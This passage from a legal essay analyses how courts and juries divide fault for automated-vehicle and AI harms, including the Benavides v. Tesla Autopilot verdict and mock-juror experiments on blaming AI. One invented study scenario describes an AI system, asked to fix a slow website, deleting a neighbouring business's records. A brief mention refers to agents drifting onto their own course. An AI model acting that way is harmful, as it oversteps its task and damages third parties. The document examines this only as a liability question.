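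Suppose a car asks its driver to take over on a freeway at 70 mph and hits a stopped truck six seconds later. Under the rule, the driver's share of fault is zero. Without it, the developer could argue that an alert driver would have braked in time, and the jury might give the driver a large share. If the crash happens 15 seconds after the request, the jury can consider what the driver did. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, argue that such clear limits stop the complexity of human-machine interaction from becoming an overly broad "liability shield".

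Experimental evidence supports a grace period but not a particular length. Claims Journal (2017) describes a study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which 26 people in a simulator switched between manual and automated driving at 70 mph. Atherton's *People are bad at taking over from autonomous cars* reports that a switch could take from 2 to 26 seconds when there was no emergency. People may react faster to an obvious danger, but the range suggests that a 10-second grace period would be too short for some drivers and longer than others need.

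A fixed period will sometimes excuse a driver who could easily have prevented the crash. But it means the court doesn't have to decide how quickly a particular driver could have reacted, and developers can't gain an advantage by having the system hand over control just before impact. The rule is less useful for ordinary driver assistance, where the car may fail without asking anyone to take over. For shared driving, Koopman emphasizes effective driver monitoring and would expect people to intervene when they should reasonably know that they need to.

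### Dividing responsibility between developer and operator

A robotaxi company can be negligent in how it runs its service even if the driving software works as designed, and that negligence can increase its share of the fault. Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, advises lawyers for injured people to examine how the company runs its service as well as the driving software. Possible failings include operating in unsafe conditions, ignoring known limitations or earlier incidents, and supervising remote assistants poorly.

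If the fleet company moves a sensor to make room for an advertisement, the developer can argue that the change caused the crash. The argument is weaker if the developer knew that fleets commonly did this. Similarly, if a fleet company turns off a restriction on driving at dusk, that is its own choice, but the developer made it possible by offering the setting. Ignoring a warning also increases the fleet company's share of fault, but it doesn't necessarily excuse the developer, because under the 1998 Restatement's commentary a warning is not a substitute for a reasonably safe design.

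The pedestrian might prove a defect against the developer and negligence against the fleet company. In *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart* (1978), the Supreme Court of California held that defendants liable on these different grounds should share the cost in proportion to their fault. A shopping cart had broken and injured a customer. The jury assigned 80 percent of the fault to the supermarket, which had been negligent, and 20 percent to the cart's manufacturer, which was only strictly liable. The court would presumably also divide a loss between a fleet company and a developer by percentage of fault.

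AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, will make fault harder to divide between developer and user. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes cases where a person uses an agent only as a tool, cases where the two plan together, and cases where the agent drifts onto a course of its own. Yao would leave the tool cases to ordinary law on defects and warnings. For shared planning, Yao draws on how courts treat people who act together.

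### Contracts between the companies

Developers and operators can also agree in advance who will pay, through an indemnity clause in which one company promises to cover the other's liability. If the fleet company has promised to indemnify the developer in full, the pedestrian can still collect from the developer, because the pedestrian never signed the contract. The developer then seeks reimbursement from the fleet company, but if that company is insolvent, the developer bears the loss.

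Such a clause can weaken the incentive liability is supposed to create. A developer that expects someone else to pay has less reason to retrain its policy, unless the fleet company can negotiate a lower price for taking on the risk. The law professor Tschider argues that contractual limits on liability distance the organizations that make AI from the harm it causes and make injured people less likely to recover damages. Passengers may have given up more legal rights by contract than pedestrians. Cowan notes that Waymo's terms require account holders to arbitrate injury claims but do not bind a bystander without an account.

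Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* restricts indemnity clauses for lawsuits under state anti-discrimination law in which automated technology materially influenced an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. The restriction would not apply to the taxi crash. The governor signed the bill on May 14, 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

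In those lawsuits, courts must divide fault between developers and deployers, the act's word for operators, according to "their relative fault for the violation". The section does not create joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows, and it does not assign the plaintiff a share of the fault unless existing law already does. It voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other, though both may still buy insurance. A developer can still rely on such a term if the deployer used the technology in an unapproved way and the developer had met the act's relevant requirements.

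A developer is liable under this section only if the deployer used the developer's technology in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. This protects developers more than the foreseeable-use rule in *Daly*. If an employer screens job applicants with a tool sold only for scheduling shifts, the developer is not liable under this section, even if the developer could easily have predicted this use.

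## How courts and juries have divided fault in driver-assistance cases

In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault for a crash in which the driver was reaching for his phone. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* describes the verdict as the first to find Autopilot defective. Tesla had won two earlier trials, and many other cases have settled.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

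The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the pretrial evidence. On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, on a two-lane road with little lighting. Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed, which it limited to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. The car kept steering, and the display showed a message that cruise control would not brake.

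He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car was approaching a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. It detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

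McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He agreed that an attentive driver would have had a clear view from at least 1,000 feet, which is about 11 seconds at 62 mph. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot back on.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) reports that Judge Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. The jury heard their two remaining claims, for defective design and failure to warn.

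### Three alternative designs

Florida allows a plaintiff to prove a design defect under the consumer-expectations test, the risk-utility test or both. Jurors must also consider what the state of the art was when the company made the product. The plaintiffs proposed three changes to the 2019 car, and Tesla (2025) answered each in a post-trial motion.

The first change was to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. Tesla told drivers in its owner's manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee turn it on elsewhere. Cadillac's Super Cruise already enforced such a limit, and the NTSB had recommended one to Tesla and other carmakers in 2017. Tesla replied that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only one, a Cadillac, restricted it by location. Tesla considered Super Cruise a different kind of system because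 it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. It also argued that restricting Autopilot would take a safety feature away from careful drivers.

The second was better driver monitoring. Tesla's car checked for hands on the wheel, while the plaintiffs wanted a camera that watched the driver. According to Tesla, only four models had one at the time. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore also suggested locking a driver out of automatic steering for a week after three forced shutdowns, which would have needed no new hardware. Tesla pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash. That supports its argument that he was in control, but it also supports the plaintiffs, because the sensor registered him as engaged while he was looking at the floor.

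The third was to make the car warn the driver or brake for hazards outside its lane. The plaintiffs asked why a car that had detected the Tahoe did nothing. Tesla answered that the detection came from "shadow mode", software that gathers data for developing future features and cannot operate the car. In 2019, emergency braking was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Extending it to objects beside the road would have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there, risking rear-end collisions. McGee was also pressing the accelerator.

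To support this answer, Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington tested 2019 cars from Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo. Bloom excluded his daytime tests, in which the cars approached a target from behind at 25 mph, because they differed too much from the crash. She allowed his nighttime tests at about 60 mph, although the cars' driver-assistance systems were off. The parties disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the equivalent features in his Tesla, and she left that to the jury. Tesla says the tests showed that no car could have avoided the collision. Even if that is true, it rebuts only the third proposal. Limiting where Autopilot works and using a camera to detect distracted drivers are both meant to keep the driver watching the road, and neither requires the car to stop by itself.

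The plaintiffs had more trouble proving that the first two changes would have prevented the crash. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped him from accelerating. Other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But McGee testified that he thought of the system as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom ruled that a jury could find that Autopilot's design had made him complacent, and that this was a substantial cause of the crash, along with his own carelessness. She did not require proof that he would certainly have left the phone on the floor with a different design.

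Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* interprets the verdict to mean that the jury accepted the proposals on road limits and driver monitoring. That is plausible, but Tesla argues in its motion that nothing shows which theory the jurors relied on, and that it should therefore get a new trial if the evidence for any one theory was too weak.

### The warnings and the crash data

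Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, a danger that might not be obvious to an ordinary buyer. She cited the name "Autopilot" and public claims by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that cars using it were safer than human drivers. In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

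Causation was again difficult to prove. Under Florida law, an inadequate warning normally cannot have caused an injury if the user never read it, and Tesla says McGee admitted he had not opened the manual. The plaintiffs replied that the manual was available only on the car's touchscreen and was hard to find. They also criticized the car's alerts, which did not depend on his reading the manual. McGee had received five audible warnings on his last drive, and one more would have triggered another lockout. Both sides could use these warnings as evidence, Tesla to show that it had warned him and the plaintiffs to show that the alerts did not work.

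Much of the trial concerned the plaintiffs' accusation that Tesla hid or destroyed data from the car after the crash. According to Tesla, Judge Bloom had found before trial that the company did not act in bad faith and that the plaintiffs suffered no prejudice, and the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed that the relevant data had survived. She eventually ruled that Tesla's handling of the data had no bearing on punitive damages, because nothing the company did after the crash could have caused the injuries. But she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects.

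Jurors may not have kept those questions separate. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told a reporter after the verdict that she thought the jury had understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. Her opinion is weak evidence of what jurors thought, since she was not in the jury room, but it gives Tesla one of its better arguments for a new trial. Tesla also objects that jurors heard about other Autopilot crashes, though Bloom had told them to treat those crashes only as evidence of what the company knew.

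### How the verdict reached $243 million

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, more than they had asked for. It assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla.

| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59.00m | $19.47m | $39.53m |
| Angulo | $70.00m | $23.10m | $46.90m |
| Total | $129.00m | $42.57m | $86.43m |

Jurors also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which were not reduced for McGee's share of the fault, so the judgment against Tesla was $242.57 million. Early reports of a $329 million verdict added the punitive damages to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, including McGee's share.

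McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, but the jury could still assign him a share of the fault. Under several liability, Tesla did not have to pay that share, which came to $86.43 million. The plaintiffs could keep whatever McGee had paid them but could not collect the $86.43 million from anyone. In a state with full joint and several liability, Tesla might have owed the entire $129 million, less any credit for his settlement. Tesla had a strong reason to blame McGee, who no longer had money at stake in the trial, because each percentage point of fault assigned to him saved Tesla $1.29 million.

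The jury's decision to assign no fault to Benavides or Angulo mattered just as much, because it meant nothing reduced their award before the division between McGee and Tesla. Marquette notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's driver instead.

Suppose McGee had been injured, with a $1,000,000 loss and the same 67 percent of the fault. California reduces an award by the plaintiff's share of the fault, however large, so he would recover $330,000 from Tesla. In Texas or Georgia he would recover nothing. Florida would have allowed him $330,000 under the rule in force when this lawsuit began in 2021, but nothing under the rule it adopted in 2023. A carmaker could therefore owe tens of millions of dollars to an injured bystander but nothing to an injured driver, even with the same defect and the same division of fault.

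### Judge Bloom's ruling and the appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. She refused in a decision made public on February 20, 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). The appeal was pending on July 9, 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed a joint brief supporting Tesla (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). The groups argue that Florida law requires a car to be reasonably safe, not foolproof. They call the verdict's effect an "innovation tax", arguing that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding others and that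 Tesla could have limited its exposure by leaving out driver assistance altogether.

The plaintiffs had answered this argument before trial. They claimed that Autopilot created a danger of its own by encouraging drivers to stop paying attention, and that manufacturers must guard against carelessness they can foresee. A car without Autopilot would not pose that danger, so it would not need a camera or road restrictions to control it. The business groups have a stronger argument about hindsight. Driver-facing cameras were rare in 2019, and a juror who has since become used to them could easily forget that.

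The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of a defect. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury blamed the driver for most of the accident. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence for punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a state appeals court did not let the plaintiff seek punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. It reasoned that the system was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings.

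Bloom distinguished *Banner* because the plaintiffs in her case had evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them, and that other manufacturers had avoided them. Tesla replies that the *Banner* court also had an evidentiary record, and that Bloom later barred the jury from using much of the evidence that had made her case look different. This is a serious objection, because a federal court applying Florida law normally must follow the state's appeals courts unless it has good reason to think the Florida Supreme Court would disagree.

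Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant". Tesla applies that limit to its own $42.57 million share, for a cap of $127.71 million. According to the Chamber's brief, Bloom used the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The business groups object that under her reading, a defendant with 1 percent of the fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. A defender of Bloom's reading could say that punitive damages should reflect all the harm the defendant's conduct helped cause, without a reduction for other people's fault. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also relies on a pretrial agreement that it says caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages.

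Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages it owes. The table shows what Tesla would owe in total under each result if the compensatory award stays the same.

| Result on appeal | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.57m | $200.00m | $242.57m |
| Tesla's reading of the Florida cap | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
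| Tesla's constitutional limit | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | None | $42.57m |

Tesla reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Excluding legal fees and interest, that decision will have saved Tesla money only if the appeals court removes nearly all the punitive damages, reduces the compensatory award or throws out the verdict.

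### The defense verdicts of 2023

Two California juries had earlier found for Tesla. Justine Hsu's Model S swerved into a curb on a city street in 2019 while she was using Autopilot, and she said the airbag broke her jaw. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury awarded her nothing. Some jurors said afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself.

Micah Lee died in 2019 when his Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at about 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. His two passengers survived with severe injuries. The plaintiffs blamed Autopilot for the sudden turn. Tesla answered that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on. In October 2023, the jury found no manufacturing defect. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says the jurors had "no trouble" clearing Tesla, though they split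 nine to three.

What the plaintiffs set out to prove may explain Tesla's loss in Miami better than the victims' innocence does, since Lee's passengers were as blameless as Benavides and Angulo. Hsu and the plaintiffs in Lee's case claimed that the car had steered wrongly. Without a defect, the jury had no fault to assign to Tesla, however badly anyone had been hurt. The Miami plaintiffs could concentrate on where Tesla let drivers use Autopilot and how it checked that they were watching, without having to show that Autopilot had steered wrongly. Both of those choices lie outside the trained model.

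Their braking proposal came closer to challenging the model, but the car had detected the Tahoe. The parties disputed whether Tesla should have let that detection trigger an alarm or the brakes, so no expert had to propose different training data. In 2019, Tesla also used trained networks mainly to recognize the car's surroundings, while engineers still wrote many of the rules for steering and braking. The verdict is therefore weak evidence of how a jury would judge a late stop by a fully trained driving policy. The two defense verdicts don't provide that evidence either, since the Lee jury may have doubted that Autopilot was on.

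### The Uber death in Tempe

Responsibility can be divided very differently when the person supervising the car works for the company that built the system, as in the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. The board found that Herzberg contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk, and it criticized Arizona's oversight of testing.

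The NTSB did not assign percentages of fault, and its conclusions about cause are not admissible in a civil trial. (Bloom kept similar NTSB conclusions from the *Benavides* jury.) Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber within weeks of the crash, so no jury divided the fault. If a jury had assigned 50 percent to the safety driver, 30 percent to Uber and 20 percent to Herzberg, Uber would probably have owed 80 percent of the loss, its own share plus its employee's. Tesla did not have to pay McGee's 67 percent because he was its customer, not its employee.

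In the criminal proceedings, almost all the blame fell on the employee. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber in March 2019, but a grand jury indicted the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors have to prove a crime against a particular defendant, so the decision not to charge Uber doesn't mean that its conduct was reasonable.

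### What settlements conceal

A jury in Walter Huang's case might have had to decide more directly whether the system's steering was defective. In March 2018, his Model X was on Autopilot when it left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit a concrete barrier, killing him. The NTSB found that Autopilot had steered the car out of the lane because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not reacted, probably because a game on his phone had distracted him. Tesla settled with his family for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, just as the trial was due to begin.

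Although Huang was the driver, California's comparative-fault rule gave Tesla a reason to pay his family. If a jury had divided the fault as the Miami jury later did, the family would have recovered a third of its losses.

Tesla settled more Autopilot cases in 2025 and 2026. One concerned Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old who died in 2019 when a Tesla using Autopilot hit his father's pickup on a California freeway. Like Benavides, he was a bystander with no share of the fault, and a trial could have shown whether a second jury would divide responsibility similarly.

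The few verdicts are a poor guide to what Tesla usually pays. Cases tend to reach trial when the two sides disagree sharply about their value, and the rejected $60 million offer suggests they did in *Benavides*. A confidential settlement might reflect strong evidence of a defect, a sympathetic victim or just the cost of a trial, and outsiders can't tell how much the parties reduced the amount because of the driver's mistake.

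## What experiments show about how jurors assign blame to AI

A verdict form records a jury's percentages but not its reasons, so the *Benavides* verdict doesn't show why the jurors gave the driver 67 percent of the fault, or whether some of them were really blaming the software. Researchers can study such questions with mock jurors, who read about an invented lawsuit and decide it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for generative AI, which writes text or carries out computer tasks on request. The study examined what people do with their blame for an AI system once they learn that they can't legally assign it any fault.

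### Four accidents

They recruited 199 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first learned a simplified legal test, under which a party is at fault if it acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and the harm was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four invented lawsuits, all over a loss of $100,000:

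- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan made recordings of an influencer's cloned voice, one of them with an AI tool. A scammer used one of the recordings to trick her husband into paying a ransom.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition ignored an AI diet plan's warning to see a doctor. He ended up in the hospital because of a weekly fast that his friend, not the AI, had suggested.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long excerpts for other users. The author lost his book deal.
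- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deleted a neighboring business's records from their shared server. The neighbor had ignored advice to make backups.

In each case the victim sued both the AI's user and the company that developed and deployed it. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI itself. Thirty-six percent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so in almost 40 percent of answers about the manuscript and the lost data, but in only 16 percent about the kidnapping and 10 percent about the diet. One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for the lost data and put no separate blame on the company, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

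Other researchers have found that people blame machines. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, participants in the United States, Japan and Germany on average rated the moral responsibility of AI systems above the midpoint of the scale. It is less clear why. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link, but they asked about the AI systems participants used in daily life, not the ones in the lawsuits.

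### What happened to the AI's share

Participants then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the victim, the user and the company. Ninety-seven of the original answers had given the AI some fault. In 71 of them (73 percent), part of that fault moved to someone other than the company, which the researchers call "blame leakage". Only the user's share rose in 31 answers, only the victim's in 23, and both in 17.

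Three participants initially assigned the same percentages of blame for the leaked manuscript: 10 percent to the author, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the editor and 15 percent to the AI. The table shows how each participant replaced the AI's 15 percent, and what the author could then collect under comparative fault and several liability.

| New division of fault | Author | Company | Editor | Author collects | Author collects if the editor has no money |
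|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Author and editor take more, company takes less | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The absolute measure of leakage uses the top row as its standard, so any real increase in the author's or editor's share counts. The proportional measure uses the middle row. It removes the AI and scales up the other three shares until they total 100 percent, which here means dividing each by 0.85. Only the division in the bottom row counts as leakage by that measure. Nguyen and colleagues found proportional leakage in 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent. (They left out two answers that had given the AI all the fault, because there was nothing to scale up.)

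The gap between 73 and 27 percent matters because the right standard depends on the law. If a company is liable for its AI as an employer is for an employee, it should bear the whole 15 percent, and most of these participants treated the victim or user too harshly. But participants who scaled up everyone's share did what some states do with an insolvent defendant's share, and by that standard only about a quarter of the answers look wrong.

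Even the lower figure may overstate the problem. The paper's percentages imply that 25 of the 97 answers came from the kidnapping and diet cases, in which the researchers had deliberately left out any evidence that the company's system caused the harm. A participant who moved the AI's share of the fault to the user in one of those cases may have been correcting a mistake. The study also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing about the AI's legal status, so some participants may have changed their answers simply because they reconsidered.

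### Do jurors adjust their findings to avoid a threshold?

In the last phase, participants learned how their percentages would turn into money, and an on-screen calculator showed the result. Some learned only proportional rules, while others learned a rule with a threshold, such as contributory negligence or a bar on recovery for victims with 50 percent of the fault. The researchers expected the threshold group to adjust their findings to help the victim.

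Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had learned proportional rules. No single rule had a statistically significant effect. Across all the rules combined, learning about a threshold made an answer 3.9 percentage points more likely to end on the side that favored the victim (95 percent confidence interval: 0.3 to 7.6).

Among the exceptions, one participant lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to avoid the bar. Another raised the company's share from 10 to 51 percent, the level at which it would have to cover the user's share too. That participant justified the change by assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, though nothing in the case description suggested this. None of the participants who explained why they moved a share across a threshold mentioned the threshold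 or the money.

Many participants had no reason to move their answers across the 50 percent bar. In the group that learned about the bar, only 27 of 69 answers initially assigned the victim 50 to 70 percent of the blame, and three of those ended below 50. Participants also saw their earlier percentages and may have felt bound by them, whereas real jurors often learn the rule before they choose any numbers.

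Real verdicts suggest a larger effect. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) compares 823 jury findings from 2001 and 2005, some from states with pure comparative fault and the rest from states that bar recovery at 51 percent fault. Victims who were mostly to blame have little reason to sue in a state with a bar, which complicates the comparison. The last column of the table recalculates the pure states' figures with enough of these cases removed to make them as rare as in the other states.

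| Victim's share of fault | Pure comparative fault | Bar at 51% | Pure states with fewer cases above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 59.2% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% | 14.3% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 18.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

Most of the increase appears between 40 and 50 percent, where a jury would set a victim's share of fault if it wanted to keep the bar from applying. If missing lawsuits were the whole explanation, most of the increase would appear below 40 percent. Best and Donohue make a similar argument, and the pattern remained after they controlled for the type of case, the parties and each state's population. Best and Donohue could not measure every way states may differ, and they had too few cases to study states like Georgia, where the bar applies at 50 percent.

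### A proposal for joint and several liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception to several liability. If two or more parties carelessly deployed or used generative AI and together caused a single, unintended harm, the victim could collect the whole recoverable loss from any of them. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

The exception would help the author in the table if the editor had no money, because the company would also have to pay the editor's share. It would not restore anything the author lost because a juror had shifted the AI's fault to him, and in 23 of the 97 answers the AI's fault shifted to the victim alone. It could also make a user with a small share of the fault pay an insolvent AI company's share.

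Nguyen and colleagues think it unlikely that jurors would invent fault for a wealthy company so that the victim gets paid, because learning about joint and several liability barely changed participants' answers. The estimated effect was 0.6 percentage points, though the confidence interval runs up to 7.5. The researchers also never told participants who could afford to pay, but jurors in a real case can usually guess that an AI company has more money than a restaurant owner.

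### How far do mock jurors resemble a jury?

All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, unlike many real jurors, and had completed at least 100 earlier Prolific studies. They also had to pass a test of arithmetic and reading comprehension. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 did not finish it. Each case was one paragraph long, with no witnesses or lawyers.

The most serious limitation is probably that participants did not deliberate. A juror who wanted to assign the AI's share of the blame to the victim would have to defend that view to the other jurors, one of whom might answer that the company built the system. Discussion could also spread the mistake to other jurors. The experiment therefore shows how some individuals might divide blame before deliberating, but not what percentages a jury would agree on.

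Online experiments can still produce repeatable results. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 US adults to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. They used quotas to match the sample to the population in age, sex, education, income and employment. Participants rated the doctor's decision more reasonable if the doctor had accepted an AI's recommendation of standard care than if the doctor had rejected it (5.45 against 4.74 on a seven-point scale). One of the researchers, Kevin Tobia, had found the same pattern with colleagues about five years earlier. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on blame leakage.

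### Two driving experiments with opposite results

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, human or machine. In other stories, both drivers made a mistake, the main driver by heading for the pedestrian and the second by failing to intervene. Participants then blamed the human more than the machine.

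In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that participants overall blamed a machine driver slightly more than a human driver who made the same mistake. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, some people read stories about a car driven only by a human, and others read about a car driven only by a machine. Participants gave both kinds of driver less blame in difficult situations. In the second study, the difference in blame between human and machine was inconclusive for simple situations.

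The studies' designs can explain much of the conflict. Participants in Awad's shared-control stories could blame a careless human, while Franklin's participants had only one driver to blame. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a study of how people blame owners and their property, suggests that people who see harm look for someone to blame and may blame the only target a researcher offers. Awad's results fit this explanation. When the machine drove alone and hit the pedestrian, its average rating for blame and responsibility was 75.6 out of 100. The rating fell to 59.5 when a human was supposed to be supervising, and to 48.5 when the human was the main driver and the machine was the backup.

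This suggests that in court, the company behind a driverless taxi will get more of the blame than a carmaker whose customer was supposed to be watching the road. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants likewise put little blame on the users of fully automated cars and a lot on manufacturers and the government. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022), judges rated an identical injury as more serious when an automated vehicle had caused it than when a human-driven one had. Marchant and Bazzi predict that jurors, too, will be especially harsh and will award punitive damages more often.

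The result for shared control is less certain. The human received about 17 points more blame than the machine in each of Awad's first two studies, but only 2.6 points more in the last, which used realistic news stories and a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that participants in another study of partly automated cars blamed the system and its manufacturer more than the driver. Awad's participants rated the human and the machine on separate scales, so they could blame both heavily, whereas a jury has to divide 100 percent of the blame among the parties.

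### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws on several well-known accidents and their media coverage for the idea that blame falls on the nearest human. EPIC, a group that promotes ethnography, summarizes a moral crumple zone as something that protects the technology at the operator's expense. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who are legally responsible for a flight even while software controls nearly everything the plane does.

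Elish's cases show that this can happen, but not how often. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea in an online experiment. Participants gave drivers most of the blame for crashes that the researchers thought the drivers could not reasonably have avoided, according to *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (Young, 2022).

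The mock-juror results only partly fit Elish's idea. The jurors assigned the AI's fault to the user in 48 answers and to the victim in 40, so the person operating the system was only slightly more likely to bear that fault than the victim.

### Verdict forms and instructions

A judge could tell jurors to base the victim's percentage of fault only on what the victim did, not on the AI's mistakes. That would be consistent with *Daly*, under which a court subtracts only the part of the loss caused by the plaintiff's own carelessness. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, but it includes no instruction for jurors who blame the AI anyway.

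A verdict form could also ask jurors to divide fault in two steps, first between the victim and the defendants as a group, then among the defendants. A juror who thought the author was 10 percent at fault would write 10 and 90 before deciding who should take the AI's share. None of these experiments tested this approach, which might protect the victim, though not the user.

In driver-assistance cases, the form could ask separately about the company's own decisions, such as where drivers can use the feature and how the car checks their attention. Jurors who are reluctant to blame a machine might then focus on the people who designed it. Awad and colleagues warn that careful instructions may not remove such biases and suggest that federal safety rules may be necessary.

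Lawyers have long disagreed about whether to tell jurors about the bar, the share of fault above which a victim recovers nothing. *The Rise and Fall and Perhaps Rise Again of the "Blindfold Rule"*, by Leibman, Bennett and Fetter, proposed an experiment to test the effect of telling them. Best and Donohue report that jurors who knew about the bar tended to assign the victim slightly less fault but also awarded less money, so the overall effect was about the same. Withholding the information may not keep the bar from influencing jurors. Wisconsin judges do not tell jurors about it, yet only 1 of the 28 Wisconsin juries in Best and Donohue's data put the victim above 50 percent. Best and Donohue would abolish the bar. Until a state does so, even a small shift of fault toward the victim can push them over the bar and eliminate the whole award.

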